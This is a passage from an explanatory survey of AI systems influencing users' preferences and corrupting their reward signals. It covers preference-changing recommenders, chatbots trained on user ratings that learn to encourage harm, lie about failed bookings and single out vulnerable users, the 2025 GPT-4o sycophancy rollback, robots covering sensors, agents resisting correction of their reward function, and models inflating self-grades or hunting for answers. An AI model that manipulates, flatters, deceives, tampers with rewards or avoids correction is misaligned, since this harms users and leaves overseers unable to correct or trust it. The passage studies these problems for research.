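For Bob, it permits only inaction, because under his natural rewards he would object to any policy that ever shows the content. If the system shows him the content once in three steps, for example, the total falls from 30 to −80 by his natural rewards, though it rises from −300 to −100 by his influenced rewards.

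The requirement can also block clearly good actions. Suppose the system could show Bob fact-checks, which he would welcome in his natural state but hate in the influenced one. His objection counts because the system could bring about the influenced state, even though he would never object unless it did. The requirement therefore favors inaction, and this may be unjustified, particularly in education or therapy, where the purpose is to change people.

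Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward avoid clearly undesirable influence in all of Carroll and colleagues' examples without someone choosing the right θ⋆ by hand, and they do so mostly by recommending inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer has to accept either this caution or a judgement about which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

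### How far ahead the agent plans

A shorter horizon limits how the agent can influence people. An agent that plans only three steps ahead will not find a way of influencing someone that takes ten steps to work. It also has less time to make up for the reward it gives up while changing someone.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about finite, deterministic DR-MDPs with two states of mind, where the agent can cause an irreversible change from the first to the second. Let r₁ be the average real-time reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after the change, and r₀ the highest average without it. If r₁ > r₀, then for a sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person, because reaching the influenced state loses only a limited amount of reward, while the total gain from being there, which averages r₁ − r₀ per step, grows with the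 horizon.

Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the arithmetic is similar. Influencing him yields 110 less reward than doing nothing on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss.

A short horizon can be worse than a long one when the harm comes later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts a news feed gives a reward of 5 for a news story and 8 for clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the reader loses trust for good and gives 2 for news and 1 for clickbait. An agent that considers only the next step shows clickbait first and earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 over ten steps, whereas showing news every time would have earned 50. An agent that plans all ten steps shows clickbait only at the last step, because it can't reduce any later rewards there.

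YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but an agent that can plan further ahead may discover how to make users addicted. Lengthening the horizon can make influence optimal or stop it from being optimal. In one constructed example, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may choose videos one at a time, each time picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the resulting data, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, so its effective horizon is the length of the session.

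### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the reward comes from the people a chatbot talks to. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that other language models simulated. The researchers collected ratings of the current model's conversations, trained on them, and repeated the process. There were four settings:

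- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
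- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

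Adding safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

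The study is strong evidence that training on ratings can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but weaker evidence that models learn to change preferences. In the therapy and political settings, the model catered to wishes and opinions the users already had, and in the booking setting it hid facts from them. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's, because the model influenced what users did in order to get better ratings later. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users. They also found no clear increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the theorem on long horizons.

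### The sycophancy rollback of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

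OpenAI's tests before release failed to stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If a reward based on such ratings teaches a model to be sycophantic, a test based on the same ratings is likely to count this as an improvement. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and has said it will add one.

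The case shows that the problem can occur in a widely used product, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also doesn't establish that the model changed what users wanted, since a model can get a thumbs-up just by giving agreeable answers.

OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Feedback over a longer period might well penalise flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward a model for making users easier to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes that do not depend on user ratings, such as training that explicitly steers the model away from sycophancy.

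### Changing selves and the case against preferences

Philosophers were debating whose evaluation counts long before chatbots existed. Carroll and colleagues trace much of the discussion to Parfit's work of the 1980s, including his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considered judging a life as a whole, from no particular moment, but concluded that this is not possible in practice because every judgement is made at some point in time. He also discussed the present-aim theory, which holds that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. This theory is close to the initial-reward objective, especially if the agent replaces the initial preferences with the current ones each time it plans. An assistant that did this would encourage Derek to become a poet, then stop once he hated it.

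Later philosophers have tried to combine the judgements of a person's different selves. Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of their utilities. Carroll and colleagues regard this as real progress, but they object that someone must choose the weights, and that a person who reconsidered them at every decision might make inconsistent plans. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein address the narrower question of when one person may nudge another. They suggest that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by their own later judgement. This test resembles the final-reward objective and has the same weakness, since a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation. Pettigrew's stricter test requires the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it, and ParetoUD extends this test to many steps and many selves.

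A more radical response is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, rejects the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences, or with a group if it maximises the satisfaction of the members' combined preferences. It argues that preferences are not the fundamental facts about what people value, the fundamental evidence of it, or the final standard for how a system should act. In Alice's case, for example, the assistant satisfied her preferences by the end, so nothing would have gone wrong if satisfaction were the standard.

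*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different lengths of time, and that they form many of them through interaction, including with AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences may therefore succeed by shaping them, and its success does not show whether it respected people's agency.

One reply is that changing the target doesn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the reward functions in a DR-MDP could represent instructions, well-being or values instead of preferences. A person's values can change too, and an agent can influence them. If the designer makes Derek's well-being the target instead of his ambition, the assistant will probably leave him alone, but the designer will have overruled what Derek says he wants most.

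A defender of preferences can also answer *Constructive Alignment* by including influence in the model. Comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without the system can show whether the system shaped them. However, a test for influence would flag both a good teacher and a skilled manipulator, so the designer still needs a way to distinguish them.

The person's own views about being influenced might help. In Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP, Bob can give a low reward to seeing conspiracy content, but he cannot directly object to becoming a conspiracy theorist. They suggest extending the reward to cover changes in his state of mind. Natural Bob could then welcome persuasion by evidence and reject manipulation. The influenced Bob might judge the same change differently, so the designer would still have to decide which Bob's view to use.

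## Reward signals that the agent can corrupt

An agent can also raise its reward by altering the process that computes or delivers it, without changing the person it serves. This is reward tampering, sometimes called wireheading after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. It cannot happen in an MDP as usually written, because the agent's actions can change the state but not the reward function.

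*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, although they are inside its body. The chapter also places the reward computation in the environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". This is a modeling rule, and the builder still has to make it hold in the real system. Real rewards come from sensors, code or people, and an agent that cannot set its reward to any value may still have an action that raises it by interfering with the source.

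### Covering the dirt sensor

The cleaning robot could corrupt its reward signal once we let it cover its dirt sensor and collect +1 at every later step. The table compares its optimal policy, which covers the sensor as soon as the floor gets dirty, with cleaning without covering the sensor. We calculate the true values from the original rewards, which we take to be the owner's.

| Policy | Observed value, clean floor | Observed value, dirty floor | True value, clean floor | True value, dirty floor |
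|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor when it is dirty | 8.35 | 6.51 | 8.35 | 6.51 |
| Cover the sensor when the floor is dirty | 9.53 | 9.00 | 5.26 | 0.00 |

Changing the discount factor would not help. The robot can observe at most +1 per step, and cleaning subtracts 1, so cleaning is always worth at least 1 less than covering the sensor. A penalty of more than about 2.5 for covering the sensor would make the robot clean again. But the designer would have to foresee this behavior and would need something other than the covered sensor to detect it.

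### A model with two rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the MDP to represent this problem. Their corrupt-reward MDP has a true reward function R and a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

C leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works and turns every reward into 1 where the sensor is covered. The designer wants a high total of R, but the agent sees only R̂. The measure of an agent's performance is its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would have.

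If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, a policy that earns a true total of G in the original world earns 100 − G in the mirror world. Suppose the best possible total in the original world is 90 and the worst is 10. The policy's regret is 90 − G in the original world and G − 10 in the mirror world. These add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more. In general, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

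An agent can still do badly when only a few states are corrupt, even if it can reach and stay in every state and many states have high true rewards. With ten states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 per step, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Both learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so they never get evidence from elsewhere that a high observed reward is corrupt.

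Learning becomes possible when the agent can also get evidence about a state's reward from other states, for instance by hearing a person's evaluation or watching a supervisor. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can find the true reward of any state that it can check either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, since most of the reports from those 2q or more states will be correct. For example, three states are enough if at most one is corrupt.

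This assumption suits a sensor that fails in a particular place. But a covered sensor gives false reports wherever the robot goes, so the other reports have to come from different sources, such as a ceiling camera and the owner. A majority vote also fails if the sources share a bias. The result helps only an agent that tries to learn the true reward, because an agent that maximised whatever the majority reported would gain by corrupting most of the sources.

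The same paper considers quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among states that look good enough. Suppose 100 states look good enough and five are corrupt. A random choice lands on a corrupt state 5% of the time, while a maximiser always picks a corrupt state if that state looks best. The method depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

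*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the reward function and changing the information it receives. An agent could change the function by rewriting the program that turns sensor readings into rewards, or change the information by covering the sensor.

A proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber aims to remove the agent's motive for changing its reward function. Let sₜ be the state at time t and Rₜ the reward function in place at that time. A standard agent planning at time k maximises the sum of Rₜ(sₜ) over future steps, so it scores each future state with the reward function that will be in place then. Under the proposal, the agent maximises the sum of Rₖ(sₜ) instead, so it scores every future state with its present function.

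Suppose the robot could spend one step rewriting its program so that every later step earned a reward of 100. A standard agent would value this plan at 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Under the proposal, the robot judges the plan by its present reward function, which gives 0 to a floor that stays dirty. The plan is therefore worth 0, and the robot cleans.

An agent may resist correction of its reward function. Suppose the designer mistakenly set the reward for cleaning to −5 and now wants to change it to −1. Under the current function, leaving a dirty floor alone is worth 0, while continuing to clean, as the robot would after the correction, is worth about −0.46. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid the correction.

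Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent plans as if it will always act on its current reward function, so it has no motive to change or protect that function. In their grid example, the initial function wrongly rewards collecting rocks, and passing the user corrects it to reward diamonds. A standard agent changes the function to reward both and collects both. An agent that foresees the effect of the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores this effect lets the user correct it and collects diamonds, as intended.

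These conclusions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the function, for example, the robot might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

Judging plans by the present function also does not fix the problem of the covered sensor, because the unchanged function still gives +1 for a reading of "clean". Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the floor instead of on the latest reading. A robot that remembered covering its sensor could still believe that the floor was dirty, and would then get no reward for covering it. But the reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the observations would have to contain enough information to form them. With either design, the designer still has to work out which reward is right.

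*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a practical learning method. When the agent has a new experience, the method predicts the policies the agent would learn with and without it. The method scores both policies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

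If the estimates are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. Such estimates are hard to get. The method needs initial data in which the agent does not exploit the reward, and for the grid worlds Opryshko and colleagues collected it in versions where the exploit was unavailable. In one of these tasks, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, so they supplied a model of the world without this illusion to score the policies. A designer who does not know where the reward can go wrong may be unable to provide such data or such a model.

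### Evidence from constructed tests

The arguments about motives apply to agents that plan well, but a trained agent may never try to tamper. Researchers can test whether it does by making tampering possible. In an early result from 2024, Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward (recounted in Metoyer, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, 2026).

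Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models grade their own answers and used the grades as the reward. On a summarisation task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95, while an external measure of quality stayed near 0.05. When the external measure set the reward, quality reached about 0.20. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on it, so the incentive explains part of the inflation. The other model, Mistral-7B, still got 75% of its arithmetic answers right while inflating its grades.

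*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the covered sensor example. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid could carry dirt to a bin or hide it from a sensor, and the reward counted the squares that did not look dirty. The trained robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 or so but delivered no dirt to the bin. Another robot, which was penalized for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, also scored 23 and delivered two of the four pieces.

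The penalty exactly measured the gap between the sensor's count and the dirt delivered, but only because Osei had listed every way of creating that gap in this small world. The penalised robot also trained longer and learned from demonstrations of cleaning without creating such a gap, so the penalty may not explain all the improvement. Both robots trained on a single layout.

Language models can also earn misleading rewards without training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on text versions of safety grid worlds, including the one with the tomatoes. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a true score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. The prompts did not state the goal, so a gap does not show that a model knowingly deceived its sensor. In other grid worlds, reinforcement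 learning widened the gap between observed and true reward for smaller models.

In the robot example, tampering yields more reward than doing the task, but Metoyer studied a case in which abandoning the task yields less than solving it. Agents in two small key-and-door games earned a bonus for satisfying three artificial needs, and one action reset all the needs at once. Each bonus equals the fall in a quantity that starts at 0.75, so the terms cancel when summed, as in potential-based shaping, and the total bonus can never exceed 0.75. On all 200 sampled layouts of each game, at least one way of solving the task earned more than 0.75. Yet the agents learned to solve the first game in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned to solve the second game in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it.

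Ensuring that the best policy gains nothing from tampering may therefore not be enough if the agent never learns that policy. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored the first game in every run. Metoyer calls the failure wireheading, but the agents' policies stayed close to random, and a random policy will often reset the needs by chance. The result is better evidence that easy reward can disrupt learning than that the agents learned to seek it.

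### Ordinary training and use

Evidence from ordinary training is less direct. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a coding model tested its submissions in a separate environment so that changes it made while working could not carry over into the check. They also removed material that could reveal the reference solution, used another model to look for cheating, and gave no reward for successful cheats. These precautions show that the developers took the risk seriously, but not how often the model would have interfered with an unprotected check.

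Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested frontier coding models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. This is plausible, but the experiment observed finished models in a special test and did not observe their training. Looking for the answer is also weak evidence that models tend to tamper with the reward process, because it leaves that process intact, as did much of the cheating in the Anthropic study.

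Claims that models tamper with their reward signals in real use need separate evidence. The 2025 ChatGPT update affected real users, but flattering a user into giving a thumbs-up does not alter the software that records the rating. A model deployed with fixed parameters also receives no reward while people use it, though it could still tamper with something that affects later training, such as the records developers use to compute rewards.

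### Whether tampering is a separate problem

We can describe the covered sensor as ordinary misspecification. If the state records whether the sensor is covered, the robot has a valid MDP whose reward function gives +1 for a dirty floor with a covered sensor. The owner would give that state 0, so the reward is a wrong proxy and the theorem on hackability applies. Everitt and colleagues (2017) similarly treat a faulty sensor, a hijacked reward channel and a game score that rewards the wrong behaviour as cases of one problem, in which the observed reward differs from the true reward.

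The later paper adds that one cannot identify tampering from a standard MDP alone. Whether an action counts as tampering depends on which part of the world we regard as the reward function and which conditions the designer meant to hold. This supports the misspecification view, since the mathematics needs no new category, but it also means that a standard MDP omits information the designer needs.

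The case for a separate category is strongest when the agent can replace the reward function. Even a correct reward function can fail then, because it cannot penalise anything once the agent has replaced it. Africa and Ting class wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. They argue that most reward hacking calls for a better specification, but that wireheading calls for a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

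The misspecification view is mathematically correct, but treating corruption as a separate category is more useful to someone building a system, because it directs attention to the sensors, code and people behind the reward. Isolating these from the agent is one defence, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that it will hold against increasingly capable agents, so they also want to remove the agent's motive to corrupt the reward.

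The reward is hardest to isolate from the agent when it comes from people. A developer can run a test suite on a separate machine, but a person has to read an answer before rating it, so the model's output always reaches the source of the reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand, when that behaviour tends to accompany better answers. The paper distinguishes this from reward tampering because the model need not be trying to raise its reward, or even be aware of its training.
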